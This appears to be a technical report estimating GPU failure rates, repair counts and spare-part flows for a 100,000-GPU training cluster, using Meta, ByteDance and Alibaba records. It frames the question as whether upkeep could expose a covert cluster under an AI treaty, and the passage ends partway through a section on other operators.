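# Hardware failure rates and maintenance staffing in large GPU training clusters

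## What fails in a GPU cluster and why upkeep could reveal a hidden one

A GPU training cluster is a group of computers that together train one artificial intelligence model. Each computer holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. A fast network joins the computers so tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs can share a single calculation for weeks or months. Hardware on this scale breaks every day, and someone has to find the faulty machines, repair them and fit new parts.

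This upkeep also matters for arms control. Some proposed international agreements on AI would restrict large clusters, and a state that joined one might hide a cluster from the other parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the preamble, the treaty's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify compliance. The draft would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The question here is what people and parts a hidden frontier-scale cluster must receive after it is built, and whether outsiders could notice them.

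Proposals for verifying AI agreements already rely on both people and parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers, and suggests using customs data to track key components. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add information from data center suppliers, since a data center contains many specialised components besides AI chips. MIRI goes furthest, arguing that a secret training network of tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit each one, and that no state could guarantee that all of them would stay silent. That argument depends largely on the number of sites. A single large site with a resident crew might need far fewer people, and its visibility would then depend on the number of repairs per day, technicians per shift and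 crates per month.

### The hardware, from the chip outward

An H100 package contains the GPU chip and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. A technician cannot replace a bad stack on its own, so a permanent HBM fault normally means replacing the whole GPU module.

A server, which many papers call a node, usually holds eight GPUs. The GPUs exchange data over direct high-speed connections, while ordinary processors, memory, drives and network cards supply them with work. The table shows Nvidia's published parts list for its own H100 server, the DGX H100, multiplied by 12,500, the number of servers that 100,000 GPUs fill. Servers from other makers differ in detail.

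| Part | Per server | In 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU with its HBM | 8 | 100,000 |
| Main processor | 2 | 25,000 |
| System memory module | 32 | 400,000 |
| Solid-state drive | 10 | 125,000 |
| Network card for traffic between GPUs | 8 | 100,000 |
| Other network card | 2 | 25,000 |
| Power supply | 6 | 75,000 |

That makes 850,000 components before anyone counts fans, cables or switches.

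In a rack-scale system such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, direct wiring joins all 72 GPUs in a rack of servers so that they work as one large machine. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, warned that one failed GPU or optical part in such a system could take down the entire rack unless designers made the systems less fragile.

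Data travels from the network card through a cable to a switch, then through further layers of switches to the rest of the cluster. Copper cable works for distances under about 3 metres. Longer links use optical fibre with an optical transceiver at each end, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Patel and Nishball describe a network with 98,304 transceivers, one per GPU, at just the server end of the first layer of links. Optical links are also more prone than copper to flapping, which means that the link drops and comes back, often many times. If a GPU's network card fails, the GPU has no other route to the network. The GPUs in a server depend on one another so closely that losing one card, transceiver or GPU normally puts the whole server out of use.

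The equipment that supplies a cluster's power and removes its heat is the part that outsiders see best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, recognises data centers in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This shows how much capacity one careful public search can leave unlisted, and why a second kind of evidence would be useful. The gap does not measure how much capacity has been successfully hidden, because Epoch AI does not try to catalogue every site.

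### Synchronous training and checkpoints

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every GPU computes its share of the calculation. The GPUs then combine their results, called gradients, which determine how to adjust the model, and all begin the next step together. If one GPU stops, the others sit idle because they can't finish combining the results. The communication software also normally fixes the list of participants at the start, so changing the list means rebuilding the connections among all of them. One GPU failure may therefore force a restart of the entire job, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on about 16,000 GPUs.

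Operators limit the loss by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state. After a failure, the job reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. In an example from Patel and Nishball, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs takes two seconds per step and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. A failure just before the next save wastes 99 steps, equal to 229 days of work by a single GPU.

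The restart takes time as well. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, broke the delay at Meta into its stages. Finding a replacement machine could take up to five minutes when the job had to go back to Meta's scheduler. Rebuilding the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The job then had to load the checkpoint and get through a slow first step. In all, recovery at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, and the team put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. Only 8 minutes in every 18 remained for useful work, an effective training time of 44%. (Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which the job makes useful progress.)

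Meta shortened the search for a replacement machine by keeping warm standbys, which are tested spare servers that are already running and can replace a failed one within minutes. It also divided the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs each, so a fault stops only the replica where it occurs. By the team's measurements, these changes raise effective training time to 80%. However, just as many parts break as before, and each faulty server still needs attention.

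### Failure rate and mean time between failures

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of running time. GPU failures are usually counted per GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. For whole fleets, operators often count failures per 1,000 servers per day. The mean time between failures is the inverse of the rate. If each GPU fails λ times per hour on average, the mean time between failures is 1/λ hours for one GPU and 1/(Nλ) hours for a cluster of N such GPUs.

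In Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a GPU fails once every 50,000 hours on average, or almost six years. With more GPUs of the same reliability, the average time between failures is 50,000 hours divided by the number of GPUs. A server with eight therefore has a failure every 6,250 hours, or about 260 days. A cluster of 1,000 has one every 50 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one every 30 minutes.

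The same arithmetic governs checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time on copying, and saving too rarely wastes it on repeated work. If a save takes time c and the interval between saves is t, the fraction of time lost is roughly

c/t + Nλt/2

because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest at t = √(2c/(Nλ)). Epoch AI estimates that a save took about 2.5 seconds in the Llama 3 run, which at 16,384 GPUs gives an interval of about four minutes and a loss of 2.1%. With the same saving time and a failure every 30 minutes, the best interval falls to about 95 seconds and the loss rises to about 5%, not counting the restart itself.

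These formulas assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, but real hardware departs from both assumptions. Manufacturing and installation faults show up during a break-in period when equipment is new, and a few bad machines can fail repeatedly. A GPU can also fail well before the mean time to failure. If that mean is six years and the rate is constant, about 16% of GPUs would fail at least once in the first year.

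The 50,000-hour figure is also a weak basis for counting broken parts. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing the GPU-hours of the Llama 3 run by all 419 unexpected interruptions, including those caused by software bugs. It therefore measures how often something stopped the job rather than how often a GPU breaks.

### Interruptions, removals, repairs and replacements

Published records mix four kinds of event, and estimates of staff and parts depend on keeping them apart.

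An interruption is an event that stops a training job, whether or not any part is broken. *TrainMover* (2024) divides interruptions into planned ones, such as scheduled maintenance, and unexpected ones, such as a GPU crash. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Wan, Liu and colleagues collected the incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months and found that 17.3% of the incidents were deliberate restarts by engineers to change code or data. For the other incidents, the error message is not a reliable sign of the cause. The team traced 62 cases of illegal memory access in ByteDance's larger jobs. Broken HBM can produce this error, but faulty user code caused 41 of the cases.

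Software or an operator takes a server out of service by removing it from the pool of usable machines, and some of the servers removed are healthy. Wan and colleagues built their system to remove a whole group of suspect machines when it cannot quickly find the faulty one, because idle GPUs cost more than a few unnecessary removals. A bad server can also stay in use for a long time. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to only seven servers. The interruptions involved invalid numerical values or silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days.

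A restart clears many faults, but when it doesn't, a technician has to repair the machine in person. Patel and Nishball write that fixing a GPU server takes a technician several hours at best, and that days often pass before the server rejoins the run. The time from a server's removal to its return is called the repair turnaround time. Some repairs need no new parts, and the technician may only reseat a card or clean a fibre connector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the training run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days and that automation handled the other problems. This probably refers to keeping the job running, since automation can drop a server and restart training, but somebody still has to replace a dead GPU.

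A replacement occurs when operators swap an installed part for another one, and only replacements use up spares. The replacement rate is the share of installed parts of one kind that operators must swap for new ones in a year. A part may need replacing even if its failure didn't interrupt training. For example, the DGX H100 has six power supplies but needs only four for full operation, so training can continue when one fails. Nvidia still tells owners to replace the failed unit immediately, with the server idle or shut down.

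An analyst who treats a count of interruptions as a count of broken parts can therefore err in both directions. Software faults will inflate the apparent demand for GPUs, while the count will largely miss power supplies and other parts with a built-in backup.

### The reference cluster

The worked example throughout is a cluster of 100,000 H100-class GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers. The H100 is the best documented chip to base an estimate on because Meta has published failure records for H100s in settled operation.

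Patel and Nishball put the IT power of such a cluster (the power for its computing equipment alone) at about 150 megawatts (MW). Each GPU draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server draws about 575 more per GPU. Storage, switches and other shared equipment add roughly 10%. Epoch AI's method, which multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and then by 1.14, gives 145 MW with Nvidia's stated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts per server. Cooling and other overheads typically add another 20% to 40%, bringing the whole facility's peak demand to between 180 and 210 MW.

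The largest sites of late 2026 are far bigger. The table compares the top three with an older site by IT power and by computing power in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. For the three largest, the power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and the computing power figures come from Epoch AI's data hub. Both figures for the older site come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

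| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 |
| Reference cluster | about 150 | 100,000 |

The reference cluster has about a seventh of the power of the largest site and an eleventh of the computing power of Colossus 2. It would have matched the world record in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. By Patel and Nishball's calculation, the cluster could still repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about four days. It is more than 6,000 times the size at which MIRI's draft would require registration.

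Upkeep scales with the number of physical parts rather than with computing power. Colossus 2 delivers nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with fewer than 700 for the reference cluster, because its chips are newer. A covert cluster with these newer chips would need fewer GPUs for the same work, though each might fail at a different rate.

The failure rate gives an estimate of how many parts of each kind the cluster loses in a year, and therefore how many spare servers and components the operator must keep on hand. The number of repairs per day and the hours each takes determine how many staff are needed. Any parts used beyond the stock already on site must be delivered, and outsiders might detect those deliveries.

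## Failure rates in Meta's training runs

Meta has published failure records for the 16,384 H100s that trained its Llama 3 model, for two research clusters of older A100 GPUs, and for a later training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The records use different units, so comparing them requires converting them to a common one, and the most convenient is GPU-hours per interruption. An eight-GPU server accumulates 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours in a day, and 1,000 servers accumulate 192,000, so a rate of r interruptions per 1,000 servers per day equals one interruption per 192,000/r GPU-hours.

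### The Llama 3 run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers a 54-day period of training, during which the job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or because operators changed the configuration or the data. The other 419 were unexpected.

The cluster's 16,384 GPUs ran for 54 days, or 21.2 million GPU-hours. There were 419 unexpected interruptions, or one per 50,700 GPU-hours, which is one every 3.1 hours across the cluster. Including planned stops, there was one interruption per 45,600 GPU-hours. The cluster had 2,048 servers, so there were 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If failures were independent, chance alone would make the unexpected-interruption rates uncertain by about 10% in either direction.

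Meta sorted the unexpected interruptions by cause. The shares in this table follow from Meta's counts.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| HBM | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
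| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.7% |
| Power supply | 3 | 0.7% |
| Server chassis | 2 | 0.5% |
| Input/output expansion board | 2 | 0.5% |
| Other software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |
| Main processor | 2 | 0.5% |
| System memory | 2 | 0.5% |

These shares match the ones Meta printed except in the top row, where Meta's table has 30.1% instead of 35.3%. The printed percentage is more likely to be wrong than the count, because the counts add up to the total of 419 while the printed percentages add up to 94.9%.

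The slip appears to have affected a more widely quoted number. Meta attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, which is exactly the sum of the six printed GPU percentages, but the counts give 268 of 419, or 64%. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* repeated both of Meta's percentages, which often appear in secondary sources.

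The total share of interruptions caused by hardware is less certain. Meta puts it at about 78%, including suspected cases such as silent data corruption and unplanned maintenance on individual servers. Counting everything except software bugs, other software dependencies and communication timeouts gives 356 interruptions, or 85%. The error in the top row would account for most of the difference between these figures. In a later article on hardware reliability, Meta (2025) attributed "over 66%" of Llama 3's interruptions to failures in components such as memory, processing units and network switches. *Resilient AI*, a slide deck by Meta vice president Rabinovitsj, gives 55.4% for an unspecified run. The definitions of hardware failure evidently differ, so the counts are a better starting point than any of the quoted shares.

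### Two research clusters with A100 GPUs

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyses 11 months of records from two Meta clusters built to the same design. RSC-1 has about 16,000 A100s and was used for general machine learning, including large language models. RSC-2 has about 8,000 and was used mainly for computer vision. Together they ran 4 million jobs and used more than 150 million GPU-hours. More than 90% of the jobs were smaller than one server, and the largest on RSC-1 used 4,096 GPUs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its running time, because failures are more likely to affect large jobs.

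The team calculated each cluster's failure rate using only jobs with more than 128 GPUs. It counted a failure when the scheduling software marked a server as failed, or when a job crashed at about the same time as one of its servers failed a critical health check. These checks ran every five minutes. The method excludes most ordinary bugs in users' code, which the Llama 3 count includes, but it counts faulty drivers and file system problems.

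RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, or one per 29,500 GPU-hours (192,000/6.50). RSC-2 had 2.34, or one per 82,100 GPU-hours. Meta also replaced GPUs about three times as often in RSC-1, which suggests that the hardware's condition differed, and not just the way failures were counted. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's workloads strained the GPUs more. Lockwood, in a commentary also titled *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, calls this a bad explanation and asks whether RSC-1 had been in service longer. Whatever the cause, failure rates differed by a factor of almost three between two clusters of the same design at the same company, so an estimate for a cluster that nobody has inspected can hardly be more precise than that.

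RSC-1's 30-day average failure rate also varied over time, from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, or from one per 76,800 GPU-hours to one per 11,000. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023. The team later added a health check for file storage, which began taking many servers out of use. In early summer 2024, a few servers with bad network links raised the rate on both clusters. Some of the variation comes from better detection, because new checks tend to raise the measured rate by revealing faults that were probably there before.

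Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and about every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. Both projections follow from RSC-1's rate of one failure per 29,500 GPU-hours. At RSC-2's rate, the 16,384-GPU job would fail every 5 hours and the 131,072-GPU job every 38 minutes.

The figure for 1,024-GPU jobs doesn't fit this pattern. Kokolis and colleagues report a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours, while RSC-1's overall rate would give about 29. Lockwood converts the 7.9 hours into one failure per server every 42 days, compared with 154 days at the overall rate. Kokolis and colleagues also report about 10 hours for jobs four times as large, which should fail four times as often. Repeated failures may have distorted the 1,024-GPU figure, since one job of that size restarted 35 times after a server failure. The overall rate is the safer basis for an estimate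 at 100,000 GPUs because it pools all the larger jobs.

The team found 24 "lemon nodes" in RSC-1 and 16 in RSC-2. These are servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail but that the usual health checks and repair process don't catch. The 24 lemon nodes in RSC-1 made up 1.2% of the cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Detecting and removing such servers cut the failure rate of jobs with at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%.

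In these servers, GPUs were the root cause in 28.2% of cases and system memory modules in 20.5%, whereas system memory caused only 0.5% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 table. The sample of about 40 servers is small, and the team chose them because they were unusually bad. Still, technicians may deal with far more faulty memory modules than a table of interruptions would suggest.

### The run on 32,000 GPUs

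Salpekar and colleagues published failure data in 2026 from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about one interruption per 83,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, the whole job would have stopped about nine times a day.

The team's table of causes lists 678 unexpected interruptions, which would take about 72 days to accumulate at this rate. The last two columns below show these counts and those from the Llama 3 run as interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so that the causes can be compared.

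| Cause | Interruptions | Share | Rate | Rate in Llama 3 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 155 | 22.9% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PCIe device | 122 | 18.0% | 0.41 | not listed |
| Communication timeout | 61 | 9.0% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Operating system kernel fault | 39 | 5.8% | 0.13 | not listed |
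| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% | 0.13 | not listed |
| Numerical error or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% | 0.02 | not listed |
| System memory | 2 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| System cooling | 2 | 0.3% | 0.01 | not listed |
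| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 1 | 0.1% | under 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All causes | 678 | 100% | 2.30 | 3.79 |

The overall interruption rate fell by 39%, and a decline in faulty GPU compute accounts for most of the drop. HBM is now the leading cause of interruptions because its rate per server fell only slightly, while the rate for faulty GPU compute fell much faster. Salpekar and colleagues describe HBM problems as having risen, which is true of their share of interruptions (from 17.2% to 22.9%) but not of their rate per server.

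Some of that decline may reflect a change in how faults were classified. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's main processors and its GPUs, drives and network cards. Salpekar and colleagues write that the PCIe failures involved drives with a serious firmware bug and GPUs that reported errors, so some faults in this row might have counted as faulty GPUs in the Llama 3 table. In the A100 clusters, 43% of PCIe errors on RSC-1 and 63% on RSC-2 coincided with the error code for a GPU that had lost its connection. But reclassification could explain only part of the decline. Even if every PCIe failure in the newer run were a GPU fault, the two rows would total 0.58 per 1,000 servers per day, less than half the 1.34 for faulty GPUs in the Llama 3 run.

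Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in interruptions to fixes for specific failure modes and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a GPU prevents it from causing further interruptions but doesn't repair it. Rabinovitsj describes similar screening before a job begins, in which software checks that every GPU in a server is visible, runs short communication and training tests, replaces faulty devices and marks them for maintenance. Faults that this screening catches don't interrupt the job, but a technician may still have to deal with them. Repairs have therefore probably fallen by less than interruptions.

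Other interruptions need no repair. The kernel faults and similar system hangs were typically transient, and rebooting the server cleared them. Communication timeouts occur when GPUs wait too long for one another, and the cause could be a broken part, a network problem or a bug in the training code.

Silent data corruption is probably undercounted. Meta estimates that it affects about one device in a thousand, which would mean about 100 GPUs in the reference cluster. In the 32,000-GPU run, seven servers caused interruptions through silent data corruption. If each had one bad GPU, the rate was about 0.2 per thousand. Either screening had already removed most of the bad GPUs, or some were still returning wrong results without anyone noticing.

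### Scaling the rates to 100,000 GPUs

Kokolis and colleagues found that a job's failure rate rose nearly in proportion to its number of GPUs, for jobs of 32 to 4,096 GPUs. This rule is less accurate between different clusters. The Llama 3 rate implies an interruption every 1.5 hours for a job of 32,768 GPUs, but the later run was interrupted only about every 2.5 hours. Meta's engineering improvements evidently outweighed any extra difficulty from doubling the size.

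The 32,000-GPU run had one interruption per 83,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU run would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues instead give 18 minutes for a run of this size, which works out to one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day. That is 2.8 times the rate they measured at 32,000 GPUs.

The paper explains that a larger cluster fails more often, but the scaling rule already accounts for that. The paper gives no reason why each GPU should also fail almost three times as often. Its introduction describes the 18 minutes as an estimate "from our studies", while a later section attributes it to production data. The paper includes no count of failures or table of causes at this size. Its test on 98,000 GPUs doesn't help establish the failure rate either, because it was short and the team deliberately shut down part of the job to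 time the recovery.

Meta pre-trained Llama 4 on 100,000 GPUs, according to an abstract from @Scale, an engineering conference series. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that training jobs of this size "frequently stop and restart" because of hardware faults. Neither source gives a failure rate.

The 18-minute figure could be a projection from RSC-1's older A100s. At RSC-1's rate of one failure per 29,500 GPU-hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 17.7 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not cite Kokolis and colleagues, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the figure adds no new evidence about H100s.

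Another possibility is that the 100,000-GPU cluster was new. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) lists faulty network cables and GPUs that servers can no longer detect among the most frequent failures, and notes that both are more common early in a server's life. Rabinovitsj also says that Meta was an early adopter and "saw more early failures". The threefold difference is well within the range over which RSC-1's failure rate varied in a single year.

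The larger network is a less convincing explanation. A cluster of this size spans several buildings, and Si and colleagues describe three layers of switches within each building and further links between buildings. But switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions at 32,000 GPUs. They would have to fail about 35 times as often per server to raise the total from 2.3 to 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day on their own.

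### Interruption rates for the reference cluster

The published rates differ by almost a factor of three, so an estimate for the reference cluster should use a range. The table assumes that all 100,000 GPUs work on one job around the clock.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 32,000-GPU run | Llama 3 run | 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs |
| GPU-hours per interruption | 83,500 | 50,700 | 30,000 |
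| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Time between interruptions | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Interruptions per day | 29 | 47 | 80 |
| Interruptions per year | 10,500 | 17,300 | 29,200 |

Two separate records support the low rate. RSC-2 had 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and the 32,000-GPU run had 2.3. This rate describes settled clusters with an experienced operator and good automated screening. Epoch AI's estimate of a failure every 30 minutes is based on the middle rate. RSC-1's record also agrees with the high rate, but the two may not be independent, since Meta may have derived the 18-minute figure from RSC-1.

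A covert cluster would probably start near the high rate or above it, particularly if its operators had never run a cluster this large. At the rate of RSC-1's worst 30-day period, the reference cluster would have about 219 interruptions a day. The rate should fall as operators remove bad servers and fix recurring faults, and the middle rate is a reasonable assumption for the average over several years.

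Roughly four-fifths of the interruptions in the low and middle cases would involve hardware, or about 22 a day at the low rate and 37 to 40 at the middle rate, depending on whether the Llama 3 hardware share is 78% or 85%. Some of these would be fixed by a reboot or by reseating a cable. Faults that screening catches before they stop a job would add to these totals.

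## Failure rates at ByteDance, other operators and on newer hardware

Meta's figures for H100s range from one interruption per 83,500 GPU-hours to one per 30,000. Other operators have published enough data to test that range, although most count something slightly different. Their records also cover Nvidia's newer B200 and GB300 chips.

### Automated recovery at ByteDance

*MegaScale* (2024) is an early account of training on more than 10,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Its failure figures come from a production run that used "more than 10,000 GPUs" for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. The GPUs were probably from the same generation as the A100, since ByteDance's largest cluster in September 2023 used that generation. The paper's main result comes from a separate test on 12,288 GPUs, which measured speed and produced no failure record.

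The paper gives neither the exact number of GPUs nor the exact duration. If "several weeks" means three to eight, 100 restarts on 10,000 GPUs would be one per 50,000 to 134,000 GPU-hours. This range overlaps with Meta's and is too wide to show which company's cluster was more reliable.

During the run, a monitoring program on each server sent regular heartbeat messages about the state of the training processes to a central controller. When a heartbeat contained an error or failed to arrive, the controller paused the job and told every server to test itself. The tests measured how fast data moved between the network cards, memory and GPUs inside each server, and then between neighbouring servers on the same switch. The controller blocked the servers that failed from the job and replaced them with the same number of servers that had passed. Training then resumed from the latest checkpoint.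 Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the job made up its lost progress within another 15 minutes.

This process resumed the job automatically after more than 90% of the faults. Engineers had to investigate the rest, such as defective GPUs that hung only occasionally and passed the self-tests. When one hung, the healthy GPUs waiting for it logged a timeout, so engineers looked for the GPU that hadn't logged one.

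About 0.5% of the machines also ran much more slowly than the others, although a standard test of single GPUs had shown no clear differences. At that rate, the reference cluster would have about 60 slow servers, which a count of interruptions would not include.

### ByteDance's incident table

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, a later ByteDance system, and list 55,365 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. They call a failure explicit if an error message or exit code indicates its cause, and implicit if the job merely hangs, slows down or produces invalid numbers. Of the incidents, 71.7% were explicit failures, 11.0% were implicit failures and the rest were deliberate restarts. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement of whether each kind of incident indicates a broken part.

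| Incident | Type | Count | Share | Broken part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | Explicit | 19,968 | 36.1% | Possible |
| Code or data change | Deliberate | 9,582 | 17.3% | Unlikely |
| Main processor overloaded | Explicit | 6,095 | 11.0% | Unlikely |
| System memory full | Explicit | 5,567 | 10.1% | Unlikely |
| Job hang | Implicit | 5,506 | 9.9% | Possible |
| Disk full | Explicit | 2,755 | 5.0% | Unlikely |
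| InfiniBand network error | Explicit | 1,599 | 2.9% | Likely |
| File system not mounted | Explicit | 1,176 | 2.1% | Unlikely |
| Remote storage error | Explicit | 1,104 | 2.0% | Unlikely |
| Software container error | Explicit | 781 | 1.4% | Unlikely |
| Drop in training speed | Implicit | 442 | 0.8% | Possible |
| Operating system crash | Explicit | 203 | 0.4% | Possible |
| GPU memory error | Explicit | 188 | 0.3% | Likely |
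| Invalid numerical value | Implicit | 148 | 0.3% | Possible |
| External service error | Explicit | 128 | 0.2% | Unlikely |
| GPU unavailable | Explicit | 76 | 0.1% | Likely |
| Disk fault | Explicit | 47 | 0.1% | Likely |

Elsewhere the paper gives 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures, but the rows add up to 39,687 and 6,096. The difference in implicit failures equals the number of invalid numerical values, 148. The paper does not explain the difference in explicit failures.

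Only 3.4% of the incidents fall in the "likely" rows. Almost half are in the "unlikely" rows, where typically a program ran out of memory or disk space, a storage service failed, or an engineer stopped the job on purpose. Most of the rest are CUDA errors, which can come from a faulty chip or a faulty program. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs.

Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 92 incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses and 3 of 4 invalid values. If the hangs, CUDA errors and invalid values in the full table split the same way, about 24% of all incidents would involve infrastructure. The hardware share is probably lower, because the team counts remote storage and other shared software as infrastructure.

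By contrast, hardware caused about four-fifths of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. The mix of jobs probably explains much of the gap. Wan and colleagues put the platform's capacity at over 200,000 GPUs. Even if the jobs had used 200,000 GPUs continuously, the average job would have used only about 560 GPU-hours, or about three days on one server. Small jobs run new, untested code more often than a long production run does, and they are less exposed to hardware faults.

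Another ByteDance table has very different percentages. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces fault statistics from Minder, a monitoring system that ByteDance used on clusters of about 1,500 servers. GPU memory errors account for 38.9% of those faults and hardware inside the servers for 55.8%. An analyst therefore can't apply a percentage from either table to another operator's failure count. An analyst also can't calculate a failure rate from the larger table, because Wan and colleagues don't report how many GPU-hours the jobs used.

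### Two long jobs on 9,600 GPUs

A rate can be calculated for each of two production jobs that Wan and colleagues describe separately. Each ran on 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation, in 1,200 servers. One trained a conventional (dense) model for three months. The other spent a month training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input. The rates below treat these periods as 90 and 30 days.

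| | Three-month job | One-month job |
|---|---|---|
| Server eviction after an explicit failure | 128 | 71 |
| Server eviction after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Return to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| Planned code or data change | 20 | 31 |
| All incidents | 175 | 125 |
| Unplanned incidents per 1,000 servers per day | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| GPU-hours per unplanned incident | 134,000 | 73,500 |

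These counts probably leave out some interruptions, because the data for these two jobs have no category for failures fixed by restarting the job on the same servers. ByteRobust fixed 22.7% of failures this way across 19 large jobs. If such restarts fixed the same share of failures in these two jobs, the rates would rise to 1.9 and 3.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Meta measured 2.3 and 3.8 in its two H100 runs, so the two companies' servers seem to interrupt training about equally often.

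Evictions are a better guide to the repair workload than interruptions. The two jobs had 1.3 and 2.2 evictions per 1,000 servers per day, equivalent to 17 and 28 a day in the reference cluster. But one eviction can remove several servers. When a job of this size hangs, ByteRobust may evict a group of eight servers even though only one or two are usually faulty. If all 24 evictions after hangs and slowdowns worked this way, they removed 192 servers, of which at least 144 were healthy and needed testing but no new parts.

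Effective training time in the three-month job reached 97%, compared with just over 90% in the *MegaScale* run. The 3% lost over 90 days is 65 hours, or about 22 minutes per incident. Much of the improvement came from detecting and replacing bad servers sooner. ByteRobust checks the network every 30 seconds and the GPUs every 10 seconds, whereas the training software's default timeout is about 10 minutes.

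Failures became more frequent late in both jobs. The team blames this on new code that handles longer texts, and also writes that prolonged training made the cluster "more vulnerable". If hardware wear contributed, a failure rate measured in the first few months would be too low an estimate for a cluster that has to run for years.

### Alibaba and IBM

*Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one to seven failures a week in a typical 128-GPU set at Alibaba Cloud. That is one per 3,100 to 21,500 GPU-hours, or 2 to 16 times the rate in the Llama 3 run. The count evidently includes many temporary errors, since restarting the system usually fixes 73% of the failures. The other 27% would occur once per 11,400 to 79,600 GPU-hours, which overlaps with the range from Meta.

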